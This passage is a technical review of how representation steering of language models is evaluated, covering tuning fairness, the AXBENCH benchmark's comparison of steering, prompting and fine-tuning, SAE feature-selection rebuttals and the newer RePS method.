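Hsu and colleagues gave the prompt the least attention, using one wording per task for all four models and reporting its scores only in an appendix. On Qwen, the simple average of those scores over the same ten tasks is 86.8, slightly above CLAS. Some of the wordings could clearly be improved. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt includes an instruction not to respond if unsure, yet the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong. On this task, the prompt scored 62 on Llama-3.1-8B and CLAS scored 78. For the task of answering unsafe requests, the prompt contains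 only the request itself, so it amounts to the unsteered model.

### When equal tuning erased reported gains

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem well before steering existed. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three language model designs. The LSTM dated from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by automated architecture search (NAS) were recent, and both had beaten the LSTM in published results. The researchers tuned all three designs with the same automatic tuner, which needed thousands of trials to converge. The scores below are perplexities on a standard news corpus for models of similar size (lower is better).

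| Design | Best earlier result | After tuning with the same tuner |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It also won on a second word-level corpus, and on a character-level test it matched the RHN and slightly beat the NAS cell. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their set-up happened to suit LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the RHN had improved less because its inventors had already tuned it harder. They called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". Inventors typically spend far longer tuning their own method than the baseline.

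They also measured how much luck had contributed to the tuned scores. When they retrained the winning models with new random seeds, the tuner's best scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. On the news corpus that was around 0.4 points, far less than the LSTM's 10.7-point improvement. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from finding better settings. If all the settings had been equally good, the best of 1,500 trials (about the number for one of the LSTMs) would have beaten the average by more than three standard deviations through luck alone. Few trials could have won by chance because most settings were clearly worse than the winner.

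*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) reports a search of up to 100 trials per model for text generators trained against a second network that tries to spot generated text. The best result in a search was usually due in part to a lucky random seed, so the paper gives the mean and standard deviation of seven fresh training runs with the winning settings. The equivalent check for steering takes much less compute, since it only requires running the chosen strength on new instructions.

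### Plotting score against search effort

Even when all methods get equal tuning, the winner can depend on how much they get. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a curve of the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on. Researchers can compute the curve from the search they have already run, provided they picked the settings at random.

If a share p of the trials scored at or below some value v, the chance that n random trials all score at or below v is pⁿ. Doing this for every observed score gives the probability of each possible maximum, and so the expected best score. If three trials scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the expected best of one random trial is their average, 0.60. For two trials, the maximum is 0.4 with probability 1/9, 0.6 with probability 3/9 and 0.8 with probability 5/9, so the expected best is 0.69. For three it is 0.73.

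Dodge and colleagues drew these curves for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and a neural network, both classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials and the neural network had the higher one for larger budgets, so a researcher could honestly report either as the winner. They also estimated how many random search trials it would take to match the scores in a published comparison of four models. The weakest baseline needed two and the newly proposed model needed 20. With a large budget, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and which one came first depended on the budget.

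Readers usually can't check whether methods were tuned equally, because most papers leave out the details of the tuning. In a random sample of 50 papers from a major 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched.

The formula draws scores with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. In the three-trial example, this makes the estimate 0.73 even though the best score was 0.8. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to err on the low side, and derived an unbiased alternative. The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), which compared three estimators by how often each led to the wrong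 conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions, which suggests that a steady estimate can be more useful than an unbiased one.

Steering papers could draw the same curve for prompts, using candidates written by a language model as the random trials. They would need to plot the held-out score of whichever setting scored best on the selection set. The original curve uses the selection-set scores themselves, so it includes selection bias as well as any real gain from searching. With five instructions per setting, it would rise from 0.60 to 1.21 over 14 equally good steering strengths, even though the search had found no real improvement.

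Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge in *Show Your Work*. Methods have different settings to search, one trial can take far more compute than another, and years of experience have narrowed the sensible range of settings for popular methods. When comparing steering with prompting, the number of judged responses is probably a better measure of tuning effort than the number of settings tried, since generating and judging responses takes most of the compute.

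Some comparisons can settle a question even when tuning budgets are unequal. Dodge and colleagues (2019) note that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, tuning the winner more won't reverse the result. If the method with the large budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. So if a steering method is tuned over many strengths and compared with one untuned prompt, a win is ambiguous, but a loss is strong evidence against the method on that task.

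## What happened when steering faced prompting and fine-tuning on one benchmark?

Wu and colleagues ran this kind of lopsided comparison in AXBENCH. They gave each steering method 14 strengths to choose from for every concept, but gave prompting only one prompt per concept. Prompting still scored higher. The best steering vector came fairly close to the prompt on a 2-billion-parameter model, but averaged about half the prompt's score on a 9-billion-parameter model. How much this result shows about steering depends on how the team built the test and what else it tuned.

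### Concepts, data and instructions

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier tests of steering covered only a few tasks or made the model continue a fixed opening. They wanted a test that covered hundreds of concepts, called for longer answers, and included prompting and fine-tuning alongside steering.

The concepts come from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of what each autoencoder feature seems to respond to. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these descriptions. The team downloaded them in November 2024 and sampled 500 for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Both models were trained to follow instructions. Two of the descriptions are "References to rental services and associated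 equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". About two-thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, a quarter concern code, and the rest concern mathematics.

The methods that learn from examples share a set of 144 texts per concept, though the fine-tuning methods use only the 72 that contain the concept. The SAEs use none, because they come from GemmaScope and were already trained without labels. Generating the data costs less than a cent per concept.

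For each concept, the team draws ten random instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests for testing chat models, and the steered model answers each in at most 128 tokens. For example, a model may have to explain natural selection while mentioning rental equipment. The test measures whether a method can insert a topic into an unrelated answer, and it doesn't cover behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal.

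### How the score works

GPT-4o-mini is the judge, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of its three marks from 0 to 2:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Any mark of 0 makes the whole score 0, and the judge gives only whole marks, so an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every nonzero score is at least 1, if a method averages 0.24, at least 76% of its answers scored 0.

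The relevance mark is lenient because the judge is told to consider only whether the answer is on the same topic as the request, not whether it is coherent or informative. An answer can therefore get a 2 without answering the question. On the concept mark, an answer gets a 1 if it mentions the concept awkwardly and a 2 if it does so naturally.

Wu and colleagues have the judge write a short explanation before each mark, because this worked much better in their trials than asking for the mark alone. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random errors in the marks, but not the judge's consistent preference for one style of answer, if it has one.

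### Prompting came first

The table gives average scores on held-out instructions. The last column is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
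| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

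The linear probe is a classifier whose weights are used as the steering vector. Two other methods, which extract a vector by principal component analysis, averaged 0.127 and 0.105.

Prompting doesn't act at any particular layer, so its scores in each model's two columns differ only because of the concepts, the instructions and random sampling. The gap is 0.033 on the smaller model and 0.003 on the larger one, which gives a rough idea of how far an average moves when only the test material changes. Wu and colleagues report no measure of spread for any of these averages.

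On the smaller model, the prompt and LoReFT both average 0.71, and ReFT-r1, the best of the steering vectors, averages 0.57. At layer 10, ReFT-r1 is only 0.065 behind the prompt. On the larger model, which has 9 billion parameters, the prompt rises to 1.07 and LoReFT to 0.77, while ReFT-r1 drops to 0.52. Most of the prompt's lead in the average column therefore comes from the larger model. The most likely explanation is that this model follows written instructions better, which helps a prompt but not a vector. Results from two models in one family aren't enough to tell whether the gap keeps growing with size.

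The prompt wasn't reliable either. On the smaller model, at least 28% of its answers scored 0, compared with at least 76% for difference in means, the standard method for making a steering vector, and at least 83% for the SAE. The team had already picked the best strength for each concept before computing these scores.

Whether fine-tuning beat steering on this benchmark depends partly on how the two are defined. LoReFT is a version of ReFT, which Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning in AXBENCH but Wehner and colleagues' survey counts as steering. If LoReFT counts as steering, then steering beat LoRA in all four settings and tied with prompting on the smaller model. If it counts as fine-tuning, the only steering method that came near fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, which beat LoRA in one of the four settings. Under either definition, prompting clearly won on the larger model.

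Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, took too much compute to run in full, so the team ran it only on the smaller model and the first 20 concepts. Each of its scores therefore comes from about 100 answers, compared with 2,500 for the other methods. Its average of 0.676 isn't directly comparable to LoRA's 0.615, because LoRA's average includes the larger model, where LoRA did worse. On the smaller model alone, LoRA averaged 0.639, and 100 answers are too few to show which method is better.

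The paper's text gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference in means, but its table gives 81.8% and 58.7%. The table's figures are the ones to use because they equal the averages of the four settings printed beside them.

Even the correct win rates are easy to misread because they compare each method with the SAE, which scored only 0.165. ReFT-r1's 81.8% win rate over the SAE doesn't show how often it would beat a prompt, and Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison. Ties also pull the rates towards 50%. Difference in means scored 45% higher than the SAE on average but won only 59% of the time, probably because both scored 0 on all five test answers for many concepts.

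### The team's own method

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) is new in the AXBENCH paper. It learns one vector v per concept, which serves both to detect the concept in a text and to produce it. During training it works like this:

1. For each token, the method multiplies the activation h by v and replaces negative results with zero. The result, max(0, h·v), is the token's detection score.
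2. It averages the k highest detection scores in the text and adds v, multiplied by that average, to the activations of every token.
3. It adjusts v by gradient descent so that the edited model assigns a higher probability to the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty on the detection scores outside the top k pushes v to respond to only a few tokens.

At test time, the researcher stops using the automatic strength from step 2 and adds αv, as with any other steering vector. ReFT-r1 learns from full example answers, as fine-tuning does, but keeps only one vector per concept.

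The supervised steering vector in the table also learns from example answers, but without the detection part, and it came last with a score of 0.026. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) say that training such vectors at a fixed strength of 1, as earlier researchers did, fails to produce effective ones. This score therefore reflects one training recipe, and later recipes have done much better with the same kind of vector.

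In their abstract, Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 competitive on both of the benchmark's tasks, detection and steering. For steering, this is true against LoRA on the smaller model at layer 10 and on the larger one at layer 20. Against prompting, it is true at best on the smaller model, as they say in the results. ReFT-r1's lead over the other steering vectors is more secure because it doesn't depend on which strength the search picked. Raising the strength made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction, but at any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1's answers expressed the concept most strongly.

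### What the team tuned, and for whom

The strength search was the most generous part of the tuning. It tried 14 strengths on five instructions, which takes 70 scored answers per concept before the test begins, or 35,000 for one method in one setting. To put strengths on a comparable scale, the team multiplied each value by the largest activation along that vector, but the values still differed between methods. The printed samples for ReFT-r1 use strengths between 0.2 and 1.2, while a side experiment with SAEs used strengths from 0.4 to 100.

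The team did no such search for the prompt. They used a template to ask a language model for a prompt that makes the model mention the concept, "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". They used the result without comparing several drafts or checking how a draft performed before the test. The template's wording also encourages the model to sacrifice relevance, which lowers its benchmark score, so the prompt could probably have been improved.

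The team scored every method on fresh instructions, so steering's scores don't have the selection bias described in the previous section. Steering did get a real benefit from searching, which the prompt did not. A search over prompts could only have helped the prompt, so its lead is probably smaller than it would have been with equal effort. Five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, and Bao and colleagues call the procedure expensive and brittle, so a better search might have raised steering's scores. But ReFT-r1 would have had to double its score to catch up with the prompt on the larger model, which seems unlikely.

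For each method that needs training, Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings on ten concepts, which overlap with the 500, and then kept those settings for all concepts, according to an appendix. The overlap is a minor leak, since it affects at most 2% of the concepts in any one benchmark setting. The table gives the number of combinations of training settings available for the smaller model, but they don't say whether they ran all of them.

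| Method | Combinations of training settings | Strengths tried per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | none |
| LoRA or LoReFT | 40 each | none |
| Difference in means | none | 14 |
| SAE | none | 14 |
| Supervised steering vector | 48 | 14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 192 | 14 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, had four times as many combinations as any other method in this table, and among all the methods tested only the linear probe had as many. Critics complain about this pattern, although here ReFT-r1 still didn't beat prompting.

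To save computing time, the team chose the training settings for ReFT-r1 and the other vector methods by how well they detected a concept, not by how well they steered. It measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it. Detection was a poor guide to steering. The linear probe scored 0.940 on detection, almost level with the best method, but 0.098 on steering. The supervised steering vector scored 0.912 on detection and 0.026 on steering. Both might have steered better with settings chosen for steering. Fine-tuned models don't produce a detection score, so the team chose their settings by steering quality, which gave the fine-tuning baselines an advantage over ReFT-r1 in this respect.

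The choice of layer also put steering at a disadvantage. Researchers often search for the best layer to steer, but AXBENCH uses two fixed layers per model, both ones for which GemmaScope has SAEs. ReFT-r1, difference in means and the SAE all did better at the earlier layer on both models. On the larger model, ReFT-r1's score fell by more than a third from layer 20 to layer 31. At its better layer, ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 on the smaller model and 0.630 on the larger one, still below prompting on both. An untested layer might have worked better.

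The sampling settings may also have mattered. Many steering papers, including Turner and colleagues', penalise repetition when the model picks its next token. The AXBENCH team left out such penalties because ordinary users don't have them, and it had noticed that these choices can raise or lower a method's score. The decision is defensible, but it meant testing some vectors without a safeguard that their inventors used.

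These handicaps affect how well steering could have done, but they mostly don't change the finding about prompting. On the smaller model at layer 10, the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt is small enough that better training settings could have closed it. On the larger model, the untuned prompt won by so much that only a considerably better steering method could have changed the result. The leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain now lists methods stronger than ReFT-r1.

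The ranking of the fine-tuning methods is less secure. LoRA scored lower on the larger model (0.59) than on the smaller one (0.64), although the larger model is more capable and had the same kind of data. That suggests poorly chosen settings, a small training set, or both. The search covered batch size, learning rate and training length, but LoRA's rank isn't among the listed settings. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up on the same data by several of the same researchers, says a more exhaustive search might better show what LoRA and LoReFT can do. That comment is about its own runs, but judging by AXBENCH's appendix, the original search was no more thorough. Steering could therefore trail fine-tuning by more than AXBENCH shows, though better-tuned vectors could also have narrowed the gap.

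Wu and colleagues tried two variations on adding an SAE feature's vector, and neither improved the steering score. They first tried clamping, which forces the feature to a fixed value and is the approach in most of Anthropic's work on SAEs. Clamping scored 0.088, about half as much as addition. They also used the labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. They acknowledge that shallow feature descriptions explain part of the poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark when researchers select and label the features differently.

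## Was that benchmark unfair to steering?

Defenders of steering mostly object to AXBENCH's results for sparse autoencoders, which averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for a single unrefined prompt. Their technical objections are about how Wu and colleagues named and chose the features. Two broader objections are about whether a prompt belongs in the comparison.

### When the label is wrong

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, which are mostly a language model's guesses. Suppose a feature is described as "references to rental services" but responds to any talk of equipment. Steering with it might produce an answer about ladders and drills, and a judge looking for rental services would score it 0.

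Labelling errors lower the SAE's score but not the scores of the rival methods. Language models use the description to write both the prompt and the training texts for LoRA and the other supervised methods, so these methods can target the described concept even if the description is wrong for the SAE feature.

Wu and colleagues partly concede this. They tried to fix it by choosing the feature that best detected each concept, but steering didn't improve. If wrong labels were the whole problem, the change should have helped.

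The objection still limits what the benchmark shows. AXBENCH is good evidence that someone who looks up a topic on Neuronpedia and steers with the matching feature will usually get disappointing results, but weaker evidence about what SAE features can do once someone knows their actual effect.

### Features that detect and features that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains why a better detector might not steer better. Some features mainly respond to the text the model is reading, while others mainly change what it writes next. The paper measures these two roles with an input score and an output score.

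Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that a feature should promote. This list comes from the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions, directly to the feature's vector.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where it is most active. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they give the model the words "In my experience," and amplify the feature by a large factor. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions:

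P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the vocabulary size. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering adds.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is nearly zero. Steering with it at low or medium strength has no visible effect, and at high strength the model writes "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for the word "hair". When steered with it at the right strength, the model continues "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess.

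Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model's layers, features tend to have high input scores and almost no output score, and in the last third the pattern reverses. Choosing a feature by what activates it, as Wu and colleagues did in their remedy, can therefore favour features that have little effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, a 2026 paper, supports this with tests across several methods and tasks, in which the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best for steering.

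Arad and colleagues first checked their output score by counting how often steered text contained the listed tokens. Keeping only features with a score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 occurrences per text to 1.1–1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. This check is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

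Their test on AXBENCH's own concepts avoids the circularity, since the judge looks for the Neuronpedia description instead of the listed tokens. They ran it on the larger Gemma model. They copied the scores in the last four rows from AXBENCH.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
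| SAE, output score ≥ 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE in AXBENCH | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| ReFT-r1 in AXBENCH | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AXBENCH | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt in AXBENCH | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their best filtered score with the SAE score in AXBENCH. At layer 31, about three-quarters of that gain appears before any filtering, when rerunning the test with all features raises the score from 0.140 to 0.387. Filtering multiplies the score from their own unfiltered run by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

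They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini, and they drew most of their instructions from other datasets. The order of averaging probably matters too. AXBENCH takes the harmonic mean of the three marks for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each mark over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean.

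Suppose four answers address the question but omit the concept (0 for the concept, 2 for relevance, 2 for fluency), and the fifth covers the concept but ignores the question (2, 0, 2). Each answer has a 0 among its marks, so its harmonic mean is 0, and AXBENCH gives this concept 0. Averaging each mark across the five answers first gives 0.4, 1.6 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 0.83. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises scores most for methods that fail often, as SAEs do.

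The comparison with other methods is therefore unreliable, including the finding that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 by 0.470 to 0.401. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best score for a method of this kind. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's score of 0.602. It would be 86.7% if compared with ReFT-r1's 0.630.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features doesn't have this problem, since all of those runs share a judge and a scoring rule. But filtering changes what is being measured. AXBENCH tests how well a method produces a requested concept, and the filter removes concepts whose features look unpromising. If a user wants an answer to mention rental equipment and the filter has removed that concept, a high score on the remaining concepts doesn't help them. The rival methods' averages cover all 500 concepts, including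 those the filter would remove.

Filtering is still a legitimate way to predict which features will work. It needs no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per feature, so a researcher could use it to decide when to steer and when to prompt instead. The result supports the claim that AXBENCH's average hides a minority of features that steer much better than the rest.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

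Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as selecting the features. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure for naming a feature works like this:

1. For every post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. They turn the feature into a yes-or-no classifier that predicts a tag whenever this share is above a threshold.
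3. They score how well the classifier's predictions match each tag, using a version of the F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.
4. They discard tags with too few posts (they settled on a minimum of about 50) and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered the larger Gemma model at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each chosen feature. For every pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, for a total of 400 judged answers. They chose the strength by repeated cross-validation. They split the 20 instructions into four groups, picked the best strength on three, scored it on the fourth, and rotated until each group had served as the test. They did this ten times with different splits and averaged the results.

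The choice of strength is therefore free of selection bias, and it is more stable with 15 instructions than with AXBENCH's five. The researchers tuned the labelling procedure on only one layer and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) were a test of whether the procedure generalised.

Jørgensen and Hansen present their scores only in plots. They report that on several forums steering was on par with AXBENCH's LoRA scores, at about 0.6, whereas AXBENCH's SAE scores on this model were below 0.2. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, but on the overall score they acknowledge that steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting".

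Their sample answers suggest why the two results differ. When they steered with a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote about Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept but 0 for relevance, so it scored 0 overall. Steering with an "alcohol" feature disrupted the answer less. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

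### Does the rebuttal meet its own standard?

The rebuttal criticises how AXBENCH chose features, but its own selection is much more favourable. The SAEs have about 131,000 features, and the rebuttal tests only the 50 pairs that matched best, whereas AXBENCH drew its concepts at random. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels and report that the results largely agree with the published ones. This suggests that AXBENCH measured what it set out to measure, and that most of the improvement comes from testing different features and labels.

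Selection explains at least part of the gain, because Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random ones when given the original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which seems to contradict Arad and colleagues. But Arad and colleagues got their largest gain at layer 20 with a threshold of 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 that Jørgensen and Hansen used, and their gains at 0.001 were also modest.

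The new labels are also easier. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than "Layout attributes in a UI design context", and prompting improved clearly on the new labels too. Some of the rise in steering's score is therefore due to the easier labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't explain everything, because steering caught up with prompting on the concept score. That is a fair point, although keeping only the best-matching features would also narrow the gap.

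The easier concepts make the comparison with LoRA especially unreliable. The LoRA scores come from models that Wu and colleagues trained on the old, random concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags. LoRA would probably have improved on the tags, as prompting did. The rebuttal's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting was the only baseline rerun, and it still beat the SAEs. A like-for-like test would train LoRA on the same tags and count every tag, including those for which no feature works.

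In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly criticize AXBENCH for using one steering strength for all features, and they present their choice of a strength for each feature as a correction. Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength "independently for every concept", and their appendix reports that the best strength varies from concept to concept. The rebuttal differs in that it tried more strengths and judged each on more answers, which gave steering an advantage over the prompt, which got no search. Jørgensen and Hansen say that the prompt has no parameters to select, but its wording could have been tuned.

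The choice of strength matters for SAEs. *Look Before You Steer*, also from 2026, measures how much strength each feature needs to take effect. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of features at layer 36 did not respond at any strength in the tested range, compared with only 2.7% at layer 20. Layer 20 is one of AXBENCH's layers, so unresponsive features are unlikely to explain the SAE's poor score there.

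The rebuttal's complaints about the LLM judge are also weaker than they look. Jørgensen and Hansen print four answers in which the judge gave 0 for a concept that they think was present. In one, a model steered with a "training" feature drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. That answer and two of the others also got 0 for fluency or relevance, so correcting the concept mark would not have changed their overall scores. In a small trial with Danish students, people marked somewhat more generously than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

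The results also come from one model. Jørgensen and Hansen report in an appendix that they tried the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of SAEs, and couldn't steer it well.

The rebuttal shows that well-chosen SAE features steer far better than AXBENCH's average suggests. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on equal terms, and it confirms AXBENCH's finding that prompting is ahead. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a separate experiment with SAE steering, the refined method also did better than AXBENCH would suggest but worse than a plain instruction in the system prompt. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once added little over steering one well-chosen feature.

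### Is a prompt an unfair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair" because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A steering vector is built from a few dozen examples, or none, while the prompt benefits from a huge amount of earlier training. AXBENCH's task also favors prompting, since "mention this topic in your answer" is an ordinary instruction.

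This matters if the question is how much control a method gets from a given amount of supervision. Prompting then relies on a large amount of supervision from instruction training that no table of settings lists, so a researcher could reasonably also report results on a model without that training. Most of the experiments in Wehner and colleagues' survey already use models without preference training, though.

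Instruction training doesn't make the comparison unfair if the question is whether steering is a better way to control a chat model. The developer has already done that training, and anyone who can steer the model can also prompt it without further training. If prompting works better, steering is the worse method for that purpose, whatever the reason. The training also helps steering, because a steered model still has to answer the user's question fluently, and two of AXBENCH's three scores depend on that.

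The argument also applies only to the comparison with prompting. It can't explain why a steering method loses to LoRA or to another steering method, since those comparisons use the same chat model. On AXBENCH's smaller model, LoReFT roughly tied with the prompt, so instruction training didn't stop another method from matching the prompt there. Jørgensen and Hansen don't take the argument very far. They kept the prompt in their comparison, and they call steering "an exercise in controlled damage", which they say makes it less useful in production.

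### Steering as an experiment on the model

The other argument is that some researchers steer a model to learn how it works. A feature may be active whenever a text is about baseball, but this is only a correlation. If a researcher turns the feature up and the model starts to write about baseball, the feature has caused the behaviour, which is stronger evidence that "baseball" is the right label. Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs mainly for this reason. They add that the labelling method could work on models of images or brain recordings, where no one can write a prompt.

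For this purpose, steering doesn't need to beat a prompt. A prompt can make the model write about baseball without showing which internal features are involved. The right comparisons are the unsteered model, a random vector of the same size, and other features with unrelated labels. If the concept appears only with the chosen feature, the experiment has succeeded, even if the answer is clumsy. AXBENCH's low overall scores are a poor measure of SAEs as research tools, because the overall score drops to 0 when an answer ignores the question. The concept score is a better measure.

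The rebuttal's best evidence concerns this claim. Jørgensen and Hansen expected to need the output score, itself a causal test, to find features that steer. But the results hardly changed when they chose features only by how well they matched the tags. For well-matched features, then, correlation with a topic was a good guide to causal effect.

A successful steering experiment supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Arad and colleagues tried adding as much as 100 times the strongest activation that any feature had on the prompt. A model that writes about baseball when steered that strongly may not use the feature the same way when it runs normally. A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. The "primary" feature in layer 8 reliably detects its word but has almost no influence on what the model writes, so a researcher who relied on steering alone would wrongly conclude that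 its label was mistaken.

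## Have newer steering methods caught up with a strong prompt?

Several teams have proposed steering methods since AXBENCH, and two of them report matching or beating its prompt on the same benchmark. Most of the newer papers use the layer 20 concepts, for which the AXBENCH prompt averaged 0.731 on the smaller Gemma 2 model and 1.075 on the larger. Later researchers often copy these two scores into their own tables. This saves computing time and gives everyone the same target, but it means that steering methods, which have kept improving, are still compared with AXBENCH's single unrefined draft of a prompt.

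### RePS: a new way to train the vector

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, the follow-up to AXBENCH, introduces reference-free preference steering (RePS). Unlike ReFT-r1, RePS learns from pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Training aims to make the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector is reversed. The method is "reference-free" because training doesn't need a second, frozen copy of the model for comparison. The same objective can also train LoRA or LoReFT.

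*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the RePS scores next to AXBENCH's original scores. A single RePS vector scores 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.892 on the larger, compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. The prompt still scores higher on both models, by 0.125 and 0.183.

The RePS team retrained its fine-tuning baselines with the new objective. On the smaller model, this raised LoRA from 0.641 to 0.793 and LoReFT from 0.722 to 0.805, so both pass the prompt. The RePS vector scores almost as high as AXBENCH's original LoRA on this model, but 0.187 below the retrained LoRA.

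On the larger model, retraining hardly helps. LoRA reaches only 0.631, and LoReFT drops slightly, from 0.777 to 0.757. The RePS vector scores well above both, though the team didn't search exhaustively for good LoRA and LoReFT settings.

Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, concluded that vectors, LoRA and ReFT had narrowed the gap with prompting on AXBENCH but still performed worse. Wu is the first author of both AXBENCH and the RePS paper, so he had little reason to understate the progress. His summary fits the larger model better than the smaller one, where the retrained LoRA and LoReFT had already outperformed the prompt at layer 20. He also advises researchers to start with a prompting baseline.

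Wu reports a clearer advantage for RePS in suppressing a concept, where it matches the usual training objective on Gemma 2 and beats it on the larger Gemma 3 models. RePS also resists jailbreaks (inputs written to override a model's instructions) that defeat a prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. Unlike AXBENCH's main test, this one requires the prompt to hold up against a hostile user.

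### HyperSteer: a network that writes the vector

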